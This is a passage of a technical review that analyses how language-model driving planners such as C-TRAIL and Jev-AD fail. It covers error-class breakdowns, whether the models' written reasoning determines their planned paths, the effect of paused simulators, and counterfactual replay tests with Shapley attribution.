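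These percentages are weak evidence of how often a driving planner would make such mistakes. The warehouse instructions have several parts, whereas a reply in C-TRAIL selects one of five actions, and the same team wrote the instructions, the prompt and the reference answers. The language model also did the translation itself, whereas in highway-env conventional code converts the label into a number and then a target. If that code makes a mistake, it repeats it every time it gets the same input, so the fault is much easier to find and fix.

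### When the reasoning does not determine the plan

A collision can be a mapping error only if the model had decided on an action. Some driving models write out their reasoning and then produce a path as a series of coordinates, but the path may not depend on the reasoning at all.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 examples from recordings of real driving. Each example keeps the camera images, text inputs, reasoning and path separate, so the researchers could remove one and train a model on the rest. The text inputs, which they call priors, are the car's current state, its recent movement and its route. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning with access to the path the human driver went on to take.

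The table gives results for versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text. In the closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the model's plan, but the other traffic does not react to it. Higher closed-loop scores are better. The last column gives the collision ratio of the planned paths over three seconds, which was reported separately.

| Inputs | Wrote reasoning | Closed-loop score | Collision ratio |
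|---|---|---|---|
| Images and all priors | yes | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images and all priors | no | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| All priors, no images | no | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Images, priors without recent movement | yes | 87.9 | 5.1% |
| Images, no priors | yes | 79.2 | 6.6% |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference to the score. Without the priors, the score fell by 13 points and the collision ratio tripled. The second model, LLaVA-1.6, had slightly fewer collisions without reasoning and images than with them.

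Song and colleagues also altered the reasoning of their trained model. When they replaced its driving decision with an incompatible one from another scene, the closed-loop score fell from 92.4 to 92.2. In another test, they mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the model still reasoned correctly from the images but planned a path that followed the false history.

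The benchmark may explain part of this. Most cars move over the next three seconds roughly as they did before, so a model can score well by continuing the recent movement. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the priors are strongly correlated with the human driver's path. Their training data may also encourage the disconnect. GPT-4.1 wrote each explanation to fit a path it was given, and such examples do little to teach a model to derive its path from the explanation.

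Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) object in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a particular model uses its reasoning. This criticism is fair to the comparison in the table, but less so to the swapped decisions. However, Song and colleagues reported only average scores for the swap, which do not show how far individual paths moved.

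Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four existing driving models and measured how much each path changed. They subtracted the change caused by a harmless rewording, since a model might react to any new text. Changing the meaning of the reasoning still moved the paths, but much less than blanking out the cameras did. The images clearly mattered to these models, unlike in DriveMind.

Other tests had similar results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. Driving models produced nearly identical paths in each case, as long as they had images or the car's past movement. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), Alpamayo 2 planned best, but its actions fully matched its own reasoning in only 14% of scenarios. General-purpose models planned less well, but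 their actions fully matched their reasoning in 30–39% of scenarios.

A collision is a mapping error when the model outputs the right action and later software changes it, so fixing the software fixes the problem. The collisions in these tests are not mapping errors, because the models output the path itself, and the car can crash even when the simulator follows that path perfectly. If the model's representation of the traffic was accurate enough to choose a safe path, the crash is a policy error, however sensible the written reasoning was.

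With a planner like DiLu, which reasons in text and then gives a number, a mapping error can be hard to tell from a poor choice of action. Suppose the model writes that the left lane is clear and that it should move there, but then outputs 2, the number for LANE_RIGHT. It may have mixed up the numbers, or it may have picked an action without regard to its reasoning. Asking for the action's name as well as its number would help, because "LANE_LEFT, 2" would point to a numbering mistake.

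Checking the reasoning against the path while the car is driving is harder. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out that models often describe actions relative to things in the scene, such as another car, while the path is just a list of coordinates. According to an overview in *Commit2Drive* (2026), most methods only encourage the reasoning and the path to agree, and guarantees come mainly from rule-based programs outside the model.

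### Would verified action grounding help?

Cui and colleagues propose "verified action grounding" for mapping errors, but they neither describe nor test it. The faults above suggest what it should include.

The prompt should list only the actions available at that moment. C-TRAIL's sample prompt lists all five, even though highway-env has a function that returns the available ones. That function checks whether a lane exists and is reachable, and whether the target speed can go up or down. It does not check whether another car is in the way, so an available action can still be dangerous.

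The tree search needs the same restricted list of actions. In the leftmost lane, LANE_LEFT and IDLE have the same effect, but the search counts their visits separately. Suppose that after 50 trials FASTER has 19 visits, IDLE has 16 and LANE_LEFT has 15. The planner accelerates because FASTER has the most visits, although 31 of the 50 trials went to keeping lane and speed. Removing LANE_LEFT from the list would prevent the visits from being split this way.

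Action names are safer than numbers, provided the software converts them using the current scenario's table. At the default intersection, LANE_RIGHT would then cause an error instead of acceleration. The software must not substitute IDLE, because that would hide the error. The action names in the prompt should also match what the commands do, because "change one lane to the left" is less confusing at a junction than Turn-Left.

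After each command, the software should compare the intended action with its effect by checking the target lane and target speed before and after the command. Checking only that the simulator received the number the planner sent is not enough, because a 0 for LANE_LEFT arrives as a 0 even when no left lane exists. For C-TRAIL, the intended action must be the one the search chose. Enforcing the language model's recommendation instead would remove the search's protection against bad advice.

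When a check fails, the planner needs a safe default, and IDLE is a poor choice. Under IDLE, a car waiting at the intersection with a target speed of 0 stays where it is, which is usually fine, but a car approaching at 9 m/s keeps going and covers 18 metres in the next two seconds. Two SLOWER commands, one second apart, would stop it within about 10 metres. But SLOWER is not always safe either, since braking in front of a close follower can cause a collision, and a car that stops in the middle of a junction blocks crossing traffic.

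A better default would depend on the situation. If the search's first choice is unavailable, the planner could take the available action with the most visits. If the reply is unreadable, the planner could ask the language model again, as the agents in *DynaDrive-Bench* did successfully. Asking again works in highway-env because the simulator waits for the reply. C-TRAIL's calls to the language model take about 13 seconds per decision, during which a real car at 24 m/s would travel more than 300 metres. On a road, conventional code would have to choose the default at once, using the measured positions and speeds of nearby cars.

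## How often does each error occur, and what do the figures leave out?

Cui and colleagues broke down C-TRAIL's failures in four settings: the simulated highway, the simulated roundabout, and two drone-recorded datasets of German traffic, highD (motorways) and rounD (roundabouts). The table gives each error class's share of the failures.

| Setting | Policy errors | Model errors | Mapping errors |
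|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 52.3% ± 3.1 | 28.6% ± 2.7 | 19.1% ± 2.4 |
| highD | 50.8% ± 3.4 | 30.4% ± 2.9 | 18.8% ± 2.5 |
| Roundabout | 45.1% ± 3.2 | 35.8% ± 3.1 | 19.1% ± 2.3 |
| rounD | 42.6% ± 3.5 | 38.5% ± 3.2 | 18.9% ± 2.6 |
| Average | 47.7% ± 3.3 | 33.3% ± 3.0 | 19.0% ± 2.5 |

The ± values are presumably 95% confidence intervals over five random seeds, as elsewhere in the paper. Policy errors are the most common class in every row, but their lead over model errors shrinks from 24 percentage points on the simulated highway to 4 on the recorded roundabouts, where the two intervals overlap.

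The type of road makes more difference than whether the traffic is simulated or recorded. The highway and roundabout intervals don't overlap for policy errors or for model errors, while each simulated setting is close to its recorded counterpart. Cui and colleagues conclude that the main kinds of failure carry over from simulation to real traffic.

The four figures in the mapping column are strangely close, all within 0.3 points of each other. If the true share were exactly 19% in all four settings, independent estimates with intervals this wide would typically spread over about two points, and they would fall within 0.3 points of each other less than 1% of the time. This may be a coincidence, but the underlying counts would help to check this, and Cui and colleagues do not give them.

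### From shares to rates

An error class's share of failures can grow because its errors became more common or because other errors became rarer. Multiplying each share by the overall failure rate shows which happened. On the highway, C-TRAIL succeeded in 88.3% of runs and failed in 11.7%. Of those failures, 52.3% were policy failures, which is 6.1 per 100 runs.

| Setting | Failures per 100 runs | Policy | Model | Mapping |
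|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 11.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| highD | 14.3 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Roundabout | 14.8 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| rounD | 17.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

This calculation assumes that the breakdown covers the same failures as the success rate, which Cui and colleagues do not confirm.

The simulated highway has the fewest policy failures of the four settings, and policy errors have a large share there only because the other errors are rarer. These rates don't support the paper's claim that policy errors dominate particularly on highways, where "time-critical decisions amplify Q-value oscillations". That explanation is also doubtful because the simulator waits for the planner, so the search gets its 50 trials at any speed.

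In simulation, going from the highway to the roundabout adds 3.1 failures per 100 runs. If the published intervals are right, model failures increase by 2.0 ± 1.1, while the increases in policy failures (0.6 ± 1.4) and mapping failures (0.6 ± 0.7) could both be chance. In the recorded traffic, model errors account for 2.2 of the 2.7 added failures, and policy errors for none. So policy errors are no rarer at roundabouts, and the extra difficulty shows up mainly as model errors, which makes sense where the planner cannot tell which exit another car will take.

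The figures above use the success rates of the GPT-4o version, which is the version "C-TRAIL" refers to in the paper unless otherwise noted. With the GPT-3.5 version's success rates, the same shares would give 7.0 policy failures on the highway and 6.4 at the roundabout, so policy failures would be more common on the highway instead of at the roundabout. Model failures would still be more common at the roundabout, with 5.1 compared with 3.8 on the highway.

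Failure rates also vary widely between test set-ups. DiLu succeeded in 73.2% of highway runs in C-TRAIL's comparison, but in 93.3% in *SanDRA* (2025), which also used highway-env. The planner, nominally the same in both papers, therefore failed four times as often in C-TRAIL's comparison. The rates in the table describe one planner in one set of tests, so they would be a poor guide to how often language-model planners fail in general.

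### A failure need not be a collision

Cui and colleagues give a success threshold of 2 metres and write that the success rate "reflects planning success from a safety perspective". They do not explain what has to be within 2 metres of what.

The 2-metre threshold probably means that the car must finish within 2 metres of a reference position, since the paper's other two accuracy measures are the average and final distance from a reference path. It is unclear where that path comes from in the simulator, which has no human driver to copy. The threshold could instead be a minimum gap to other vehicles. Either way, a run can fail without a collision.

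The 2-metre limit on error in final position is strict, because each run lasts ten seconds and a car whose average speed is just 0.2 m/s too low finishes 2 metres short. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Gemma3-12B's slow driving gave it a 91% success rate on the highway, because success there meant avoiding collisions. It would have failed the 2-metre test if the reference car had travelled at 25 m/s, because its average speed of 20.7 m/s would have left it 43 metres behind after ten seconds.

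C-TRAIL's figures suggest that many highway failures were not ordinary crashes. The average error at the end of the path was 0.80, presumably in metres. If that average covers all runs, the 11.7% that failed could have been off by at most about 6.8 metres on average (0.80/0.117), even if every successful run ended exactly on target. A car travelling at 24 m/s that crashes and stops two seconds before the end finishes nearly 50 metres short, so fewer than 2% of runs can have ended that way. Most of the failures would then have to be runs that ended slightly off target or collided in the last moments. Alternatively, Cui and colleagues may have left crashed runs out of the average, or measured the error only up to the crash.

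At intersections, the average final error was 3.05, although 84.2% of runs succeeded. If success means finishing within 2 metres, the failed runs must have had an average error of at least 8.6 metres. A collision could cause an error that large, but so could waiting for a safer gap while the reference car drives on.

A later planner shows how loosely the two measures are connected. C-TRAIL's first author also led Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAPL*, who tested a small trained network guided by a language model in the same four highway-env scenarios. They reported collisions directly:

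| Scenario | Runs ending in a collision | Average final error |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 2.18% | 6.45 |
| Merge | 2.72% | 7.86 |
| Roundabout | 4.74% | 9.13 |
| Intersection | 5.18% | 11.23 |

GAPL's cars finished much farther from their targets than C-TRAIL's did, but few of them hit anything, even though GAPL's runs could last up to 1,000 steps. A typical GAPL run might well have failed under a 2-metre limit on position error.

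The example failures pictured in the C-TRAIL paper are all collisions, so the breakdown may cover only collisions. If so, the rates in the previous table are too high, and the comparison between settings may also be wrong. Suppose C-TRAIL collided as often as GAPL, in 2.18% of highway runs and 4.74% of roundabout runs. The published shares would then give 1.1 policy collisions per 100 runs on the highway and 2.1 at the roundabout, making policy errors almost twice as common at roundabouts rather than about equally common in both settings.

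If the error shares cover every failed run, a car that drives safely but stops 3 metres short would have been put in one of the three classes, because the shares in every row add up to 100%. But none of the three definitions fits that car, since it made no dangerous choice.

### Failures with no published cause

Policy errors account for an average of 47.7% of failures on highways and roundabouts, but Cui and colleagues give no breakdown for the merge and intersection scenarios, where C-TRAIL failed in 12.9% and 15.8% of runs. If all four simulated scenarios had the same number of runs, these two produced 52% of the failures, and policy errors could make up anywhere from 23% to 75% of the total, though the extremes are unlikely.

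The error breakdown leaves out the intersection, which is the more serious gap because it had the most failures. Mapping errors might also be more common there because the default settings accept only speed commands. The paper shows a failed merge, but its caption doesn't place it in any of the three error classes. The breakdown also omits the tests with denser traffic or aggressive drivers.

Cui and colleagues also do not report how many failures they labelled, whether people or a program assigned the labels, or how often two labellers agreed. This matters because one failure can have several causes. For example, a vehicle may be missing from the planner's picture of the scene in the same second that the prior is split between accelerating and braking.

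The paper doesn't state how labellers count failures that are both policy and model errors, and that rule can change which class ranks first. In an invented example of 100 failures, 40 are clearly policy errors, 25 are clearly model errors, 15 are clearly mapping errors, and 20 are both policy and model errors. Policy errors lead by 60 to 25 if the labellers count the mixed cases as policy errors, but model errors lead by 45 to 40 if they count them as model errors.

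The published definition of a policy error adds to the difficulty because it excludes cases in which all five replies recommend the same dangerous action. The labellers either used a broader definition, misclassified these cases, or left them out.

*GuardAD* (2026), which tests a safety check for driving models that read images and text, handles this more openly. Its four mutually exclusive classes are unsafe decisions by the ego vehicle, traffic-rule violations, sudden moves by other road users, and everything else. Any failure that involves a rule violation is counted as a traffic-rule violation. The last class includes action-parsing mismatches, which C-TRAIL would count as mapping errors. Percentages from the two papers can't be compared, because GuardAD's classes mostly describe what happened on the road, whereas C-TRAIL's describe which part of the planner failed.

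### Mapping errors without a simulator

Cui and colleagues count about 19% of the failures on highD and rounD as mapping errors. But both datasets are recordings of human drivers, and they do not explain what carried out the planner's actions in those tests.

They may have loaded the recorded cars into highway-env and driven the ego vehicle among them. In that case the usual translation faults could occur, and a recorded car might also drive into the ego vehicle because it would not react to it. Or a separate program may have turned the planner's actions into a path and compared it with the path the human driver took. A failure would then mean that the planner and the human ended up more than 2 metres apart, which could happen even if the planner's choice was equally safe.

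Highway-env's three default target speeds are poorly suited to such a comparison, because a car that holds 25 m/s for ten seconds ends up 20 metres behind a human who drove at 27 m/s. C-TRAIL's average final error on highD was only 1.03, so the software may have converted actions to movement more finely. If so, mapping errors on the recordings could be a different kind of fault from mapping errors in the simulator, even though their shares are almost the same.

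### Slow decisions

C-TRAIL needs about 18 seconds for each decision, while the simulated traffic advances one second between decisions. A ten-second highway run therefore takes about three minutes to compute, and the traffic is paused for most of that time. Because of this pause, slow decisions never cause a crash, so slowness does not appear in the breakdown.

Cui and colleagues describe a planner for use in a real car that makes a new plan every 5 to 10 seconds, while a faster controller follows it. The measured planning time is roughly two to four times that interval. In the sample scene, vehicle 712 is braking ahead. An ego vehicle that kept its speed would hit it after about 6 seconds, 12 seconds before the plan arrived. Cui and colleagues suggest saving time with stored replies or a language model that runs locally, but they report no timings for either. In the fallback without the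 language model, the tree search alone takes 3.8 seconds.

The planned interval of 5 to 10 seconds between decisions should also lead to more model errors. In the experiments, C-TRAIL could revise its choice every second. A car that follows one plan for longer gives other drivers much more time to do something the planner did not expect.

In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured what a test can miss when the simulator pauses. They had eight current models guide an agent through a simulated city at walking pace, on 36 routes in dense traffic. The simulation paused while the model was deciding in one condition and kept running in the other.

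| Average over eight models | City paused | City kept moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it with no safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions while deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions while acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |

About 84% of the collisions in the moving city happened before the model had chosen an action. These collisions don't fit well into C-TRAIL's classes, because the planner had not yet made a bad choice and no software had mistranslated one. They could perhaps count as model errors because the planner's information had gone out of date, but a faster decision would have helped much more than starting with more accurate information.

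The ranking of the models also changed. The model with the fewest collisions in the paused city was not the safest in the moving one, and another went from relatively few collisions to the most. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort, collisions while acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions while deciding, which a paused test leaves out, rose from 34.3 to 56.1. The instructions also differed between the two conditions and encouraged shorter moves in the moving city, so timing may not explain the whole difference in behaviour. The twelvefold increase should not be applied to cars, since pedestrians bumping into a slow agent are a different hazard from motorway traffic.

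Planners that use a language model can be fast. *GAPL* reports decision times of 125 to 138 milliseconds at roundabouts and intersections. Its planner is this fast because a small network picks the action and the system makes a single call to a small language model.

### Perception, control and the simulator

C-TRAIL got exact positions from the simulator, so the breakdown contains no perception failures for the highway or roundabout. In a car with cameras, the number of these failures would depend heavily on the system.

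*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined two driving programs that work from camera images and contain no language model. In simulated crash tests, each program had failed to detect the threatening vehicle or obstacle in about 4% of its collisions. The study counted a threat as detected if the program picked it up at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. Raising that cut-off from 50% to 70% increased the share of undetected threats to 7.5% for one program and 10.7% for the other.

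The study concludes that planning is the bottleneck. But a program can detect a car and still predict its movement wrongly, so the remaining 96% would include many of the errors that C-TRAIL calls model errors. The study also counts a threat as detected even if the program missed it almost half the time.

Results were very different when general-purpose models drove a real car. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four of them steer a Toyota Corolla along a 127-metre course marked by cones, with speed capped at 3.5 m/s and a safety driver at the brake. Only one of 11 attempts succeeded, the second by GPT-6 Astra. In eight of the ten failures, the model placed the lane on the wrong side of the first line of cones. The models could see the cones, so a detection test like the one above would not register this mistake.

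The course also exposed faults in control. In one attempt the model requested 1 m/s and the car reached 2.8 m/s. The steering wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a requested change when the car started from rest, and 1.9 seconds when the car was already rolling. The commands were translated correctly, so checking the translation would not help, though C-TRAIL might still class these faults as mapping errors because the car did not do what the planner intended. In highway-env, simple formulas move the car and it responds the same way every time.

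Ramabadran and colleagues group the causes of failure into perception, planning, vehicle limits, and delay, and they allow a failure to have several causes. Claude Fable 5.1's best attempt ended at a right-hand bend, where the model had set the steering to 30%. The turn was too gentle, the model had last looked at the road 20 seconds earlier, and the car could not turn tightly enough to recover. Under C-TRAIL's scheme, this attempt would be assigned to only one class, which would leave out two of the three causes.

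The simulator can also be at fault. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) examined 56 failures of a driving program without a language model, in a simulator where the other cars set their speed by the same rule as in highway-env. In 20% of the failures, another vehicle had appeared directly in front of the ego vehicle or inside it. No planner could have avoided some of these collisions, and they fit none of C-TRAIL's three classes.

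### Would newer models fail in the same way?

Cui and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4o (2024), both long out of date as of December 2026. They published only one error breakdown, so readers can't compare the two models' errors.

No one appears to have replicated the breakdown with a newer model. *GAPL*, which has the same first author and scenarios as C-TRAIL, was the most likely place for a replication, but it does not count how often each error occurs. It opens with three bad plans that resemble C-TRAIL's error classes: one relies on a motorway exit that does not exist, one changes lanes to the left when the exit is on the right, and one follows an instruction too vague to execute. Its planner is also too different to stand in for C-TRAIL, because the language model's estimates help to train the network but do not choose the action.

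*DrivingBench* covers newer models, but the failures it reports come from a single series of attempts per model, at low speed and with no other traffic. All it shows about model age is that perception and delay can still cause failures in models from 2026.

A better language model would probably change each error type's share of C-TRAIL's failures, even if the rest of its software stayed the same. Suppose a new model halved the policy and model errors on the highway, while faults in the conventional code still caused 2.2 mapping failures per 100 runs. The failure rate would fall from 11.7% to about 7%. Policy errors would then make up 44% of failures, model errors 24% and mapping errors 32%, so mapping errors would overtake model errors without becoming more frequent.

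## How can a collision be traced to its cause?

Calling a crash a policy error implies that a better choice of action would have prevented it. In a simulator, researchers can check this by rerunning the scene from a moment before the crash with the choice corrected. A substitution test does this for each component of the planner, replacing it with a correct one to see whether the collision still happens. Cui and colleagues report no such replays for C-TRAIL, so their paper doesn't show how many of its labels replays would confirm.

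### Replaying the crash

For every decision, the test needs a record of the scene, the planner's representation of it, the action the planner chose and the action the simulator executed. For C-TRAIL, the scene is the full simulator state, including each car's target lane and speed. The planner's representation consists of the relations that passed the filter and whatever the search used to predict the traffic.

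The records alone can expose a fault. If the planner chose LANE_LEFT and the target lane didn't change, something went wrong in execution. But the car might have crashed even if it had changed lanes, and only a replay can settle that. The replay starts from the same state and makes one or more of these repairs at every decision from then on:

- For a correct picture, software gives the planner the true position of every vehicle and predictions from a copy of the simulator. The planner then chooses as usual.
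- For a correct choice, a reference planner picks the action, using only the picture that the original planner had. If it could see the true scene, it would be repairing the picture as well, and almost every crash would look like a policy error.
- For a correct execution, software sets the car's target lane or speed to match the chosen action.

Three components, each either original or repaired, give 2³ = 8 combinations. The combination with no repairs is needed as a baseline because a language model's answers vary, and C-TRAIL adds more randomness through a random prior and random rollouts. Suppose the unrepaired replay crashes in 12 of 20 runs. A repair that lowers this to 10 has made very little difference, but someone who ran it once and saw no crash might conclude that they had found the cause. Even with 20 runs, each crash rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so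 the test can detect only large effects in a single collision.

Testing 100 collisions 20 times under each of eight combinations requires 16,000 replays. If each replay lasts five decisions and C-TRAIL takes 18 seconds per decision, the total is 400 hours.

The reference planner also needs a limit on its caution, because a car that stays still rarely hits anything. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a system that analyses simulated accidents of conventional driving software, requires the repaired car to behave almost exactly as before until shortly before the accident, because otherwise an investigator could always prevent the accident by freezing the vehicle. For a language-model planner, it might be enough to require the reference planner to finish its runs about as quickly as the original.

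### Why the shares do not add up

Here is an invented set of results for 100 collisions. For simplicity, each repair either prevents a collision every time or never does.

| Repaired components | Collisions prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Choice | 55 |
| Picture | 40 |
| Execution | 20 |
| Choice and picture | 81 |
| Choice and execution | 70 |
| Picture and execution | 60 |
| All three | 96 |

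The counts for the three single repairs add up to 115 because 25 of the collisions have two possible repairs and are counted twice. Either a correct picture or a correct choice would prevent 20 of these. For instance, the planner might have missed a car that it would have avoided if its picture had included the car or if it had left more room. Either a correct choice or a correct execution would prevent the other five, in which the simulator did not carry out a sensible lane change but would have carried out a command to brake.

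Six collisions disappear only when two repairs are made together. Suppose the filter drops a slow car ahead, and the planner also tends to accelerate when the votes are close. If only the input is corrected, the planner sees the car and accelerates anyway. If the reference planner makes the choice from the uncorrected input, it accelerates too, because the lane looks clear. Someone who tried only one repair at a time would find no cause for these six collisions and might attribute them to bad luck. No combination of repairs prevents the last four collisions.

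Joint causes may be common. *VERSE* (2026), a study of language-model agents outside driving, replayed 297 successful runs with faults planted in them. With one fault, 35.7% of the replays failed, and with two, 81.0% failed. If two average faults acted independently, about 59% would fail, so some of the failures probably needed both faults, unless the pairs contained more harmful faults than average.

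The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, is a way to divide the responsibility so that the shares do add up. It repairs the components one after another, credits each with the extra collisions it prevents, and averages the credit over every possible order:

| Order of repair | Choice | Picture | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, picture, execution | 55 | 26 | 15 |
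| Choice, execution, picture | 55 | 26 | 15 |
| Picture, choice, execution | 41 | 40 | 15 |
| Picture, execution, choice | 36 | 40 | 20 |
| Execution, choice, picture | 50 | 26 | 20 |
| Execution, picture, choice | 36 | 40 | 20 |
| **Average** | **45.5** | **33** | **17.5** |

The averages sum to 96, the number of collisions that the three repairs prevent together. In general, component $i$ gets

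$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of components, $S$ runs over every set of components that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the number of collisions prevented by repairing the set $S$.

Two components each get half the Shapley credit for a collision whether repairing either one would prevent it or both repairs are needed. Engineers need to distinguish these cases because in the first they can choose just one repair. Anyone who publishes Shapley values should therefore publish the eight counts as well.

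### How much should a policy tolerate?

A more basic objection to this scheme is that a cautious policy can make up for poor information about the traffic, just as a driver who can't see past a parked truck slows down. Whether a crash counts as a policy error therefore depends on how much bad information the policy is expected to tolerate.

If the test uses a more cautious reference planner that also prevents ten of the 20 collisions that previously could not be prevented without a correct picture, the Shapley value for choice rises from 45.5 to 50.5 and the value for the picture falls from 33 to 28. These values change even though the original planner and its crashes are the same.

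One of Feng and colleagues' cases has this ambiguity. A driving program called LAV stopped abruptly in a roundabout because its camera software found some resemblance between a red truck and a red traffic light. The program's estimated probability that it should brake rose to around 0.2, above its braking threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold prevented the stop, although the mistake was in the image recognition and not in the decision rule. The higher threshold doesn't correct that mistake, and it might also make the car respond less readily to a real red light.

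The objection is correct, and no method of averaging resolves it. But researchers can specify the reference planner before looking at any collisions. For example, it could treat a vehicle as present even when its position is in dispute, and brake whenever its own estimate of the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. "Policy error" then means that the planner did worse than this particular reference with the same information. Two studies with different references would still not be comparable.

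### The closest real case

In *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) swapped components in a language-model planner called Jev-AD and measured the effect on collisions. Their study is the closest published work on these planners to a full substitution test, but it falls short of one because they replaced components for whole runs instead of replaying individual crashes.

The decision model, Jev, reads a description of the situation and a fixed question, then returns a probability for each permitted answer in about 0.13 seconds, without writing text. In one condition, the description was the scene text of KoMA, an earlier language-model planner, which included positions and speeds but no forecasts. In the others, the description contained foresight: for each available action, whether and when the car would collide within the next two seconds, the shortest time to collision, and the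 car's final lane and speed. Ordinary code calculated these from predicted movements and labelled an action DANGER if the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

Qu and colleagues predicted the motion of nearby vehicles in three ways. They trained a small language model to predict how the vehicles would move and react. They also used a constant-velocity rule, which assumes that each vehicle keeps its speed and heading. Finally, they used a copy of the simulator, which gave nearly perfect predictions that no real car could have.

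The merge tests used highway-env, with one planner-controlled car on the main road and another on the ramp. Each of fifty scenes was run with five passenger commands (such as a request to hurry), which gave 250 runs and 500 results, one for each car in each run. The freeway tests consisted of 500 runs, each with one planner-controlled car in traffic recorded on two congested Californian freeways. The recorded vehicles could brake if the planner's car got in their way. The table gives the share of results that ended in a collision, with 95% confidence intervals.

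| What Jev received | Merge | Replayed freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Scene text, no foresight | 26.0% (20.0–32.6) | 48.2% (44.8–51.6) |
| Foresight, constant velocity | 2.8% (0.8–5.2) | 1.8% (0.4–3.6) |
| Foresight, trained model | 2.4% (0.6–4.8) | 2.8% (1.4–4.4) |
| Foresight, simulator copy | 2.0% (0.6–3.6) | 0.0% (0–0.7) |

Foresight prevented about nine in ten merge collisions, even with the crudest predictions. Changing the decision maker while keeping the trained model's foresight made much less difference. The collision rate was 2.4% with Jev, 2.2% with GPT-4o-mini and 0.6% with GPT-6-luna, and the confidence intervals overlap.

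Collision rates don't capture every bad choice. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored requests to stop, averaging 20.1 m/s after one, while Jev averaged 4.0 m/s. Bad predictions can also cause failures other than collisions. With constant-velocity foresight, Jev often did not slow down because the rule assumed that the car behind would not brake, so it failed to stop after 10 of 100 requests, whereas with the trained model it stopped every time.

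The roundabout results fit the objection about cautious policies. In a separate accuracy test on the roundabout, the constant-velocity rule missed 29% of the dangerous actions, while the trained model missed 7.5%. Yet Jev had no collisions in the 150 roundabout runs it drove with each one.

### Was the missing foresight a model error?

Foresight gives Jev a better picture of the traffic, but it also labels the actions that code has judged dangerous, and the accompanying instruction tells Jev to avoid them whenever a safe one exists. Jev followed that instruction in 98.7% of such decisions in the merge tests. Choosing a safe action is easy once the dangerous ones are labeled, which helps explain why three very different decision makers had similar collision rates. So although foresight fixed the problem, this doesn't show that Jev's picture of the traffic was at fault.

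The instructions changed along with the description. In the merge tests, the foresight also used the other planner-controlled car's target speed and lane, which the scene text left out. The freeway tests had no second planner-controlled car, so this extra information can't have caused the drop from 48.2% to 1.8% with constant-velocity predictions.

A further gap is that Qu and colleagues did not test GPT-6-luna on the scene text. The published figures cover three of the four combinations:

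| | Scene text | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 26.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-6-luna | not tested | 0.6% |

If GPT-6-luna, given the scene text, had collided in 25% of cases, the Shapley value would attribute 24.0 of the 25.4 points between the worst and best results to foresight and 1.4 to the better decision maker. If it had collided in only 3%, the split would be almost even, with 13.0 points for foresight and 12.4 for the decision maker. The small differences between decision makers with foresight are weak evidence of how much they would differ without it.

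KoMA's own agent, in which GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step over the scene text, is the closest available substitute for the missing test. It collided in 33.7% of cases on 30 of the scenes. This is some evidence that changing only the decision maker would not have helped, but GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model.

### Can this be squared with C-TRAIL?

Policy errors are the largest class in C-TRAIL's breakdown, whereas the Jev-AD results suggest that the model of the traffic is mostly at fault. But the two planners differ in design. C-TRAIL looks ahead, using a tree search to try out actions before choosing one. Mistakes that come from not working out the consequences of an action should therefore be rarer in C-TRAIL, which raises the share of all other errors. Jev with plain scene text has no look-ahead and is more like DiLu.

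The definitions matter even more. Constant-velocity foresight is derived from positions and speeds, which the scene text also contained. The text therefore held most of what a planner needed to avoid a collision, but Jev failed to use it. A researcher could call these crashes policy errors, because the text was good enough to choose a safe action, or model errors, because the planner misjudged how the traffic would develop. Under the first reading, the Jev-AD study agrees with C-TRAIL that policy errors dominate. The experiment can't distinguish the two readings because it changes the prediction and the safety judgement together.

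Telling whether the planner fails at prediction or at judgement would take one more test condition, in which it receives the predicted positions of all vehicles for each action but is not told which actions are dangerous. The collisions would disappear if the planner had only lacked the predictions, and continue if it could not judge which actions were dangerous.

The studies also differ in what they count. C-TRAIL's breakdown covers highways and roundabouts but not merging, and it may include runs that failed without a collision. Jev picks from a list of currently available actions, so no text has to be parsed and most of the mapping errors described earlier could not occur.

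### Safe runs need replaying too

On the merge road, the constant-velocity version had 14 collisions and the trained-model version had 12. Only six collisions happened with both, so the better predictor prevented eight and caused six new ones, a net reduction of two.

If Qu and colleagues had replayed only the 14 collisions of the constant-velocity version, the trained model would have prevented eight of them (57%). They might have concluded that bad predictions caused most of the crashes, even though the trained model hardly changed the overall collision rate. A substitution test that starts from collisions can only find crashes that the substitution prevents. To find crashes it causes, researchers also have to make the same substitution in a sample of runs that ended safely.

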